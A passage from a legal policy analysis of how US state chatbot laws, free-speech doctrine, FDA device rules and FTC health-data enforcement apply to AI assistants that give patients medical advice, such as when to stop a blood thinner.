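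Doctor supervision in that phase addresses much of the board's immediate safety concern, but not necessarily its concerns about the later phases. The case for the pilot is that patients often stop taking medicines when a renewal lapses, and that rural areas are short of doctors. A renewal is a narrower decision than the one the woman faces, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient is taking it.

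### What the new state laws forbid

Legislatures have begun to write rules specifically for chatbots, so medical boards do not have to rely on a broad reading of older definitions of practising medicine. Some of the new laws restrict what a chatbot may claim to be, others restrict a particular service, and a few require only disclosure.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to use terms in an AI product's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce the ban. Delaware's House Bill 191 forbids a "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as doctor or registered nurse. According to Cooley, it also forbids the state to license such an entity and bars the entity from practising medicine in Delaware. The ban on practising implies that the legislature thought software could practise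 medicine, but it leaves open which replies count as practice.

Seven states restrict AI therapy. Illinois and Nevada passed their laws in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026 (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). In Illinois, no individual or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" through AI except as the law allows (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Fines run up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada (Newsday). Maine made it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Vermont exempts approved research studies, and Rhode Island's law starts in January 2027 (Digital Health Insights, 2026).

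Laws described as "bans" can be quite different. According to *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an article on a little-known site, Tennessee's law forbids AI systems to present themselves as qualified mental health professionals but does not restrict other chatbots. If that is right, it is the same kind of law as California's on implied licences.

A law that depends on the word "therapy" also gives companies a reason to change their wording. Earkick at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist. It adopted the term after users wrote it in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches, and later dropped it. Newsday found the company describing the chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor". Earkick had not restricted access in Illinois, and a member of its team called the law there "very muddy".

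North Carolina's Senate Bill 963 would require a licence to operate a chatbot. The licence would be for the company or its product and would not depend on a medical degree, which avoids the problem that no AI company can qualify as a doctor. New York's S7263 is closer to the advice theory. As introduced, it made a chatbot's owner responsible for any substantive reply that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The Senate passed an amended version on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly. According to Dechert, under that version a company cannot escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. It allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

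Other states allow the service and regulate how it presents itself. Utah's HB 452 permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are software and protect what users tell them, according to Quartz (2026). California's SB 243 requires makers of companion chatbots to tell users they are not talking to a human and to have a plan for mental health crises. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon, Nebraska and Idaho have passed related laws, and those in Nebraska and Idaho take effect in July 2027.

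| What the law does | Version A: general assistant with her record | Version C: character that claims to be a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Bars implying a licence (California, Delaware) | No breach if the assistant claims nothing, though Delaware's ban on practising medicine might apply | Probably a breach, subject to the fiction defence |
| Bars AI therapy (Illinois, Nevada and others) | Does not apply to advice about a blood thinner | Does not apply to advice about a blood thinner |
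| Requires a chatbot licence (North Carolina's bill) | Would apply if the bill covers general assistants | Would apply if the bill covers entertainment apps |
| Requires disclosure (Utah, California's SB 243) | Aimed mainly at mental health and companion products | The app may have to disclose that she is talking to software |

In most states, the new laws don't change the legal position of the woman in version A. Legislators wrote them mainly for companion chatbots, false titles and therapy, and her question involves none of these.

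### Does the First Amendment protect the advice?

A chatbot's medical advice consists of words, and the First Amendment limits what a state can forbid people to say. Several federal appeals courts once gave weaker protection to "professional speech", meaning what a licensed professional tells a client. The Supreme Court declined to recognise that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court said states can still require professionals to disclose plain facts about their services, and can regulate professional conduct even if that incidentally affects speech, for example through malpractice law.

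*Chiles v. Salazar* limited states' ability to regulate professional speech as conduct. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one. It held that the law, as applied to a counsellor who only talks, restricted speech according to the viewpoint expressed, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it much more strictly.

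An AI company could use both cases to argue that its assistant only talks, and that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment. The most helpful precedent may be a veterinary case. Ronald Hines, a retired vet in Texas, advised pet owners by email and telephone, much as the assistant advises people in version A. The state disciplined him because he had not examined the animals. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Texas was regulating his speech and that its rule was unconstitutional.

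But Hines had a licence, and the more relevant question is whether a state can require one. Another appeals court was more favourable to the states on this in 2025, when it held that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice deserved only an intermediate level of review. That case concerned a non-profit that trained volunteers without law degrees to advise people facing debt suits. Unlike Colorado's ban, a medical licensing law also does not favour a viewpoint, since it applies equally to a chatbot that says to stop taking a drug and one that says to keep taking it. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority in *Chiles*, wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

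Courts have also not settled whether a model's output counts as the company's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. Even if a model's output is not the company's speech, users may have their own right to receive information.

Bans on impersonation are the safest from a free-speech objection. The Supreme Court has protected some lies, including false claims to military medals, but it has left governments free to punish fraud and the impersonation of officials. Giving a fabricated licence number to someone describing symptoms of depression is close to those cases, unless a court accepts that everyone involved understood it as fiction. A licensing board that sued over the reply in version A, where only the advice might be false, would face the free-speech question directly.

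### The federal challenge to state AI laws

State laws of this kind also face pressure from Washington. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. According to Cooley, the order provides for Justice Department lawsuits, a Commerce Department review of "onerous" state laws, and a proposal for Congress to override state laws that conflict with the policy. Payne overstates the order's effect in reporting that it blocked states from passing burdensome AI laws, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

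The Justice Department joined a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI brought in April 2026 against a Colorado law, but that law concerns discrimination by AI systems, not medical advice. The order has not stopped states from legislating on health chatbots. Five of the seven therapy laws came after it, and Delaware's ban on nonhuman practice also dates from 2026. The order also directs officials not to propose overriding state protections for children, which would protect some of Kentucky's efforts and parts of the companion-chatbot laws.

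A federal campaign against AI laws has little effect on medical practice acts that do not mention AI, unless Congress expressly overrides them. Pennsylvania has no statute on AI in health care, and its board sued under an act that applies to any unlicensed person. Spotlight PA reported that state officials indicated more suits could follow, and Pennsylvania has opened a portal where residents can report chatbots that give medical advice. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft guidelines on AI in medical practice.

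## Is the assistant a medical device?

The FDA regulates products, so it doesn't have to fit software into laws written for people, as medical boards do. In 1989 it prepared its first general policy on when a computer product counts as a medical device, according to its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019).

If a general assistant, or one of its functions, is a device, the company may need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I products, such as bandages, need no review before sale. For most class II products, the maker seeks clearance, known as a 510(k), by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. Class III products need full approval, usually with clinical trials. A device with no equivalent starts in class III unless the FDA agrees to a lower class.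 No large general assistant has any of these permissions.

### The statutory definition

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, AI with such a purpose is a device, but the FDA typically does not regulate AI that handles scheduling, billing or general wellness information.

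The reply to the woman concerns treatment, since it tells her when to stop a drug that prevents clots. But whether a product is a medical device depends on the maker's purpose for it, which one reply does not establish. The FDA's software policy gives the example of the light on a phone, which is not a device if the maker offers it for general illumination but could become one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients. An AI company would say that its assistant, like the light on an ordinary phone, is offered for general use.

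The FDA applies the definition to each function of a product separately. If a product combines a device function with others, the FDA regulates only the device function, though it may assess how the others affect it. An app's health feature could therefore be a device even if the FDA does not regulate the app's help with recipes and homework.

### How the FDA establishes intended use

A federal regulation, *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4), ties intended use to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, without having to find out what anyone at the company privately had in mind. Those circumstances include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the company does not advertise.

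The FDA added the words about design in 2021. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes the agency's explanation that the addition reflected its "longstanding and current policy".

The passage on knowledge caused a longer dispute. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a product for a use the FDA has not approved, and manufacturers feared that just knowing about such prescriptions could put them in breach. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), the FDA surprised them in 2017 with a rule that kept the passage and arguably strengthened it. After protests, the agency postponed that rule, and in 2021 it adopted a compromise under which a company is not considered to intend a new use solely because it knows that health-care providers prescribe or use its device in that way.

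The compromise protects only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from review. The maker of a general assistant cannot rely on it, because the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted the product and most of the assistant's users are not health-care providers.

A disclaimer counts to some extent under this regulation because it is one of the company's own statements. But the FDA can weigh it against the company's other statements, the product's design and how people are known to use it.

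### Software that Congress excluded

In 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. *Is my software a medical device?*, by Innolitics, a consultancy for companies seeking FDA review of medical software, lists them: administrative software, healthy-lifestyle software, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays data from devices, and some clinical decision support software.

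The records exclusion might cover the part of a health feature that stores the woman's chart, but it does not cover software that interprets the chart, and interpretation is the main reason to connect a chart.

The healthy-lifestyle exclusion applies only if the function is unrelated to a disease or condition, according to FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended For Maintaining or Encouraging a Healthy Lifestyle?*. An assistant that suggests a bedtime routine probably qualifies. The FDA may also leave alone a low-risk product that connects healthy habits with a chronic disease, such as by saying that exercise can reduce the risk of heart disease. Companies use this leeway. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into personalised wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive,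 a trade publication. This leeway doesn't cover the woman's question, because she takes her drug for a medical condition and a wrong answer could cause a stroke.

The exclusion for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care, has four conditions, which the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* sets out:

1. The software does not process medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
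2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The exclusion requires a health professional, so software that advises patients cannot qualify. If the woman's dentist put her question to the same model and got the same reply, along with the guideline behind it, the software might fall outside the device definition, because the dentist can read the guideline and judge how much the extraction is likely to bleed. When the woman asks, the exclusion does not apply, however well the reply is explained. The same software is therefore more likely to count as a device when it advises patients than when it advises doctors.

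In version B, a hospital supplies the assistant, but this makes no difference because the patient still uses it. The exclusion isn't automatic for doctors' tools either. McDermott Will & Schulte warns that makers of tools that rely on large language models need to consider whether a clinician can see enough of the underlying data to review a recommendation.

Software that no exclusion covers is a device only if it meets the definition, so the answer in the woman's case depends on intended use.

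### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation, although neither document specifically mentions AI. In the law blog article *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) add that the FDA did not seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

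| Product | Earlier position | Since 6 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a doctor one recommendation | A device, since the exclusion required a list of options or complete information | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Software that gives a doctor a risk score | A device | The FDA will leave some scores alone, such as a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours |
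| Wearable that estimates blood pressure | A device, according to a warning letter the FDA sent to the wearables company WHOOP | Can be a wellness product if the maker offers it solely for wellness and meets safety and accuracy conditions |
| Software that advises patients | Older digital health policies apply | No change |

The changes to decision support are mostly enforcement discretion, a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a rule. Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation still does not qualify for the exclusion that Congress wrote, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA could withdraw its leniency. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. That only one option is appropriate would be hard to show for the woman's question, because the right answer depends on the details of her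 case.

The new wellness policy would not cover the woman's assistant either. It mainly concerns sensors and excludes products whose outputs prompt or guide "specific clinical action". A wellness product may tell a user that seeing a professional could be helpful, but not that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger reasonably expect this to confuse people, because a user who doesn't know why she should see a doctor may not go.

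For general assistants, the policies the FDA left in place matter more. McDermott Will & Schulte report that the decision-support guidance does not supersede the agency's policies on software that advises patients or caregivers. The main one is the device software policy with the phone-light example, which the FDA first issued for mobile apps in 2013 and has since updated.

Under that policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some low-risk software for patients. This includes symptom checklists that list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor, and tools that help patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. But the FDA does intend to oversee software that analyses an individual patient's data and recommends a diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that reads the woman's chart and tells her to stop her drug three days before an extraction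 looks much more like the software the FDA intends to oversee.

The FDA's 2017 draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software Guidance*, had a separate category for software that helps patients and caregivers make decisions. JD Supra's *FDA Issues Guidance on Digital Health* explains that the FDA would have left such software alone if it was low-risk and let patients evaluate the sources behind its advice. The developer of a chatbot that cites its sources might have tried to place it in that category, although few patients could tell whether a clotting guideline applied to them. The final 2022 guidance omitted the category.

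### Is ChatGPT Health already a device?

In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the assistant is a medical device. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, published the piece in May 2026. Martin is a student fellow at the centre and Peile is a law student.

Martin and Peile argue that the FDA can look past OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment and consider "other relevant source" evidence, such as the product's design and known use. They say people will predictably use it to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. If OpenAI has not built safeguards against this, they argue, the omission is an intentional part of the design. They conclude that the product's intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and that the FDA should be "obligated" to act.

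Section 801.4 supports much of this. It does not contain the phrase "other relevant source", but it lets the FDA consider a product's design and known use, and it does not make a company's disclaimer decisive. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about health, since it has published how many do so each week.

Under § 801.4, however, such evidence *may* show intent but does not have to. If knowing about a medical use were always enough, a search engine would be a device too, because its owner knows that people look up their symptoms. The argument about safeguards is also weaker than it sounds, because Martin and Peile write that *if* ChatGPT Health lacks them, the omission is a design choice, but they do not test how the product responds to a request for a diagnosis. If it answered most such requests by sending people to a doctor, its behavior would fit OpenAI's disclaimer quite well.

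What OpenAI built is better evidence. It gave ChatGPT access to hospital records and advertised help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments. With access to a woman's chart, ChatGPT can tailor its answers to her illness. When she then gets advice from it on what to do about her drug, she is using the feature much as OpenAI designed it, so Martin and Peile do not need to call this misuse.

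OpenAI could reply that explaining a record is education, like a leaflet from a pharmacist, and that its advertising never promised treatment decisions. That describes many health conversations fairly, but it does not fit an instruction to stop a drug on a particular day. The case would probably depend on how often the product gives such instructions and whether OpenAI tries to prevent them.

In version A of the woman's case, it is arguable on this evidence whether the assistant is a medical device. In version B, a medical purpose is easier to prove because the hospital tells patients to use the assistant for questions about their care. The regulation refers to whoever is responsible for the labelling, which might include the hospital that put its name on the model. The case for calling the assistant a medical device is weakest in version C, because the company offers its characters as entertainment.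 The FDA would have to rely on what the character claims to be and on the company's knowledge that people describe real symptoms to it.

Even if ChatGPT Health is a device, a user generally cannot force the FDA to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for that unapproved purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce. Private individuals also cannot enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Martin and Peile's call for an obligation is therefore a proposal for the FDA or Congress, and the woman could not use it in court.

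### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also left open whether it already has the legal authority to take the approaches described in the paper.

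The paper's grid for assessing risk has two axes. The first is what the software does, which rises from giving information without directing the user, to directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA ranks several examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin or on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only supplies words. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

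The reply to the woman directs her to act, and an error could cause a stroke, so it would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank, because the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Software for patients may rank higher than software for clinicians on the consequences axis, since patients are less able to spot errors. The FDA would also assess entire realistic conversations. The woman might first ask what her drug does and later ask when to stop it, and testing only the first question would miss the dangerous part.

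The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to reviewing generative AI devices before sale. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the agency as saying that the idea draws on how clinicians are "evaluated and credentialed". A chatbot can't be tested on every possible question, just as a trainee doctor isn't examined on every patient she might meet, so the FDA would test a sample of skills. It would test them in the finished product, as the company intends to offer it to users, and not just in the underlying model.

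Innolitics lists ten elements for these benchmark tests. Some concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty, and not sending everybody to the emergency department. Others concern clinical skill, such as asking necessary follow-up questions and adjusting doses for kidney function. Both skills would matter to the woman, because how long some blood thinners stay in the body depends on the kidneys. The rest cover consistency across repeated or reworded questions, performance for different groups of patients, and the behaviour of software that can take actions.

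A product that passed might then need testing in conditions closer to real care. The options include checking its answers on past patients' data, running it in a clinic with its answers hidden from staff, having it talk with actors playing patients, having clinicians review real cases, and running a prospective study. Not every product would need a prospective study.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, sees these steps as ordinary medical device testing under new names and thinks the FDA skipped an earlier question. A maker normally sets requirements for a product and tests against them, but the paper does not explain how to write requirements for software whose answers vary.

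The FDA also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly supports this, partly because producing the evidence required before sale can bankrupt small companies. It also argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model, which a supplier may later change without the device maker's involvement. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

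Many device makers build on models from companies such as OpenAI, so the FDA proposed voluntary "device master files". A model developer could confidentially give the FDA information about its training data, known failures in health care and plans for notifying customers of updates. A device maker could then refer to the file, with permission, in its own application. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade publication, reports that filing would not authorise the model for any device use. The FDA asked what would make the scheme useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". OpenAI could file information to help another company's device through review while its own consumer product stayed outside the system.

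None of this settles whether a general assistant is a device. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, calls this the threshold question for many developers. The FDA acknowledged that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may fall outside its focus, but did not identify them. Covington adds that the grid does not clearly correspond to the three existing device classes. It expects that formal policy could be several steps away, because key guidance took years to follow a similar FDA discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

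### What the FDA has authorised

In September 2026 a spokesperson for HHS, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI devices.

UpDoc, a small digital health company, describes its diabetes app in a way that seems to contradict this. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the app used "patient-facing large language models" and presented it as the first cleared medical software to do so, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

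FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app describes prescription-only software for adults with type 2 diabetes. A health-care provider sets the insulin plan, including the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it, and the software calculates instructions from that plan. Patients can report their readings by voice or text, but the summary does not mention a language model. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics infers that a language model conducts the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose, though at the time it could not rule out that UpDoc's announcement concerned a different clearance.

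The two accounts would be consistent if the FDA does not count a product as generative when conventional software makes the clinical decision. In version A, by contrast, the model itself generates the advice on when the woman should stop her drug, and no clinician has limited what it can advise.

Some generative products can reach patients before any authorisation through TEMPO, a pilot programme that exempts participating companies from premarket requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to a few generative tools for reading medical images. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most companies were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by selling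 administrative tools.

### The comments and what followed

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions, with conflicting advice.

The American Medical Association has called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Provider groups told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors have an interest in that position, since they could otherwise be liable for a tool they did not build. That position is also easy to defend for software that patients use alone, because no doctor could catch the error.

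In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the FDA to apply the statutory definition of a device and its exclusions to each function before assessing risk, so that the framework's risk grid does not become a separate classification system. It also wants clear criteria for placing products on the grid. It prefers tests of specific tasks to a finding of "competency", a word it thinks could imply human-like ability.

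The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is sensible, but the assistant in version A falls on the riskier side of it, because its reply to the woman recommends a change in medication and no clinician sees the reply before she acts.

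Some patient advocates want the FDA to go further than intended use allows. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA could already do some of this by relying on a chatbot's design and known use. But a chatbot with no medical purpose is not a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms, so covering every chatbot would probably take an act of Congress.

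Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has the authority even for its own proposals on devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Federal law leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states, and an FDA test that resembles a medical licensing exam comes close to regulating that practice.

As of 3 November, the FDA still planned to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Its device centre has also listed guidance on the clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its projects for the current fiscal year. That guidance could eventually affect therapy chatbots, but it would not cover questions about blood thinners.

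## What the FTC can do about health data

The FTC has authority over most businesses, whether or not they treat patients, bill insurers or sell medical devices. That includes the company behind the assistant in each version of the woman's case. The FTC's two main tools for health data are Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids all unfair or deceptive practices, and the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA to tell people when somebody obtains their health records without permission. Only the government can enforce them, so the woman could complain to the FTC but could not sue under either.

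### Broken privacy promises

Under Section 5, a company deceives its customers if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. An AI company that promises to keep hospital records private and then passes them to an advertiser has broken the law by breaking its promise.

The promise need not be in the privacy policy. Gardner Law's *FTC Targets Health Data Sharing and Privacy Claims* warns companies that regulators may also look at advertisements, influencers' posts, FAQs and customer support material. A chatbot's replies might count too, since a user may ask it whether her records are safe, and the answer comes from the company's product.

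Punishing companies for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. The FTC can partly address this in two ways. It treats a company as deceptive if it leaves out something customers would have wanted to know. It can also call a practice unfair, whatever the company promised, if the practice causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used the unfairness argument against companies that shared health information with advertisers without clear consent.

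The FTC also objects when a company loosens a promise and applies the new terms to data it already holds. In 2004 it brought such a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' details, then rented them out and rewrote its policy. OpenAI asked users for permission when it loosened its promise about other chats in July 2026, which probably answers the objection. In November one small site reported a change to OpenAI's training policy. That change would be harder to defend if the report is right and OpenAI applied it, without asking users again, to records they had already connected.

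The main weakness of Section 5 is that it gives the FTC limited power to obtain money from companies. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to win refunds for consumers. Other routes to refunds are slower and narrower. By contrast, a company that breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the Health Breach Notification Rule, can owe civil penalties for a first violation.

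### Five settlements

The FTC built its current practice on health data through five cases against health apps and online clinics.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Legal basis | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo, a period tracker (2021) | Told Facebook, Google and others about users' periods and pregnancies after promising to keep health data private | Section 5 | None |
| GoodRx, a drug-discount service (2023) | Disclosed users' prescriptions and health conditions to Facebook, Google and other advertising platforms, against its promises | Section 5 and the Health Breach Notification Rule | $1.5 million civil penalty |
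| BetterHelp, an online therapy company (2023) | Gave email addresses and answers from a health questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising | Section 5 | $7.8 million for refunds |
| Premom, an ovulation tracker (2023) | Shared health data with Google and the analytics firm AppsFlyer, against its promises | Section 5 and the Health Breach Notification Rule | $100,000 civil penalty, plus $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC |
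| Cerebral, an online mental health clinic (2024) | Passed data on nearly 3.2 million people to LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others, and made subscriptions hard to cancel | Section 5, the federal law on online subscriptions and a law on addiction treatment fraud | About $7 million, mostly refunds over cancellations |

Every one of these companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations against them were true or its legal theories sound.

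Flo's case shows the limits of Section 5 on its own, since Flo paid nothing to the FTC. Two commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued at the time that the agency should also have used the Health Breach Notification Rule, which had been enforceable since 2010 but which the FTC had never enforced. Later in 2021 the agency took the position in its policy statement on health apps that the rule covered most of them. GoodRx became the first company charged under the rule and called the charge a "novel application".

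The FTC did not get larger payments by using the rule. BetterHelp, whose case rested on Section 5 alone, paid about five times as much as GoodRx, whose case also used the rule. The settlement orders probably matter more than the payments, because the later orders bar the companies from sharing health data for most kinds of advertising.

### The 2024 rule and the withdrawn policy statement

The FTC wrote its view of health apps into the amended *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which the commissioners approved by three votes to two. The amended rule took effect on 29 July 2024.

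The commissioners disagreed about what counts as a "health care provider". The statute behind the rule covers information that a provider, or one of a few other kinds of organisation, has created or received. It defines a provider as a hospital, a doctor or similar professional, or anyone else who furnishes "health care services or supplies". The majority read that last phrase to include any website or app that tracks symptoms, medications, sleep or diet, or that offers other health-related tools.

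Melissa Holyoak, joined by Andrew Ferguson, called the majority's reading a tautology in which an app holds a health record because its developer is a provider, and the developer is a provider because it offers the app. Holyoak argued that the general words at the end of the list of providers should cover only people who resemble the hospitals and clinicians listed before them. The majority replied that her reading would give those words no effect, and that health apps now serve the purpose of the personal health records Congress had in mind in 2009.

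Holyoak's argument could still succeed in court. A month after the FTC published the rule, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A company charged under the rule could ask a judge to adopt her interpretation, and the judge would not have to defer to the FTC's. Ferguson has since served as the FTC's chairman.

In September 2026 the FTC withdrew the 2021 policy statement. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* says that the 2021 statement had brought "minimal benefit", that the 2024 rule had superseded it, and that withdrawing it would serve President Trump's deregulatory agenda and the agency's policy against unnecessary guidance. The FTC describes each of these reasons as sufficient alone.

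Withdrawing the policy statement changed very little in law, because a policy statement only announces how an agency understands the law and binds nobody. The amended rule went through public comment and has legal force, and the FTC would have to repeat that process to repeal it. The FTC also treated the rule as still in force when it explained the withdrawal, since it said the rule had superseded the statement. It is much less certain whether the agency's current leaders want to use the rule against an AI company.

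### Would the rule cover an assistant?

The rule applies to a company that offers or maintains a "personal health record". This is an electronic record of an individual's identifiable health information that has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources and is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for that individual. The FTC adds that the offering must relate "more than tangentially" to health. The rule covers an assistant only if it meets every part of this test.

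In version A, the woman has connected her hospital chart to an account that identifies her. The chart would qualify as an electronic record of identifiable health information even on Holyoak's reading, because a hospital created it.

It is less clear whether an ordinary chat counts as a health record. In the FTC's examples, a website that only provides information about medical conditions doesn't keep such a record, but one where users log in, enter symptoms and receive possible diagnoses does. An assistant that saves the woman's questions about her blood thinner under her account is closer to the second site, although nobody designed the chat history as a symptom tracker. This result depends on the FTC's disputed view that the site's owner is a health care provider.

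The product must be **able to draw from several sources**, only one of which has to supply health information. A diet app that also reads the user's phone calendar meets this part of the test, and so does a symptom site that collects the user's location. A chatbot's health mode meets it easily because it can take data from hospitals, laboratories and Apple Health. An ordinary chat may too, because the FTC considers what the product can do, regardless of which features a particular person uses. Features still in beta count, but the rule does not cover connections that would require code the developer has not implemented.

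An assistant that can link to someone's email or calendar would therefore qualify on this point even if the woman typed in everything herself. Business groups objected that virtually every app draws on some outside source. Holyoak agreed, and argued that the statute requires the *health* information to come from several sources. A health mode would meet that requirement, but an ordinary chat often would not.

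**Managed by or primarily for the individual.** The FTC looks at whether a person keeps access to her information and can, for example, track it or take part in her own care. The woman chooses which records to connect, and the assistant uses them to answer her questions. The company could argue that the history of an ordinary chat is just a by-product of conversation. That would be hard to maintain for the patient who spent weeks discussing her headaches with ChatGPT, because she used the chat much as other people use a symptom diary.

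The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers an app only if it is more than tangentially related to health, and this is the requirement an ordinary chat is most likely not to meet. The FTC gives the example of a general retailer whose app records purchases of pregnancy tests and maternity clothes. Those purchases reveal something about health, but the rule does not cover the retailer unless it sells, markets or promotes features of the app as health-related. A general assistant resembles that retailer if it has no health feature and its company never advertises one, even if many of its users describe symptoms.

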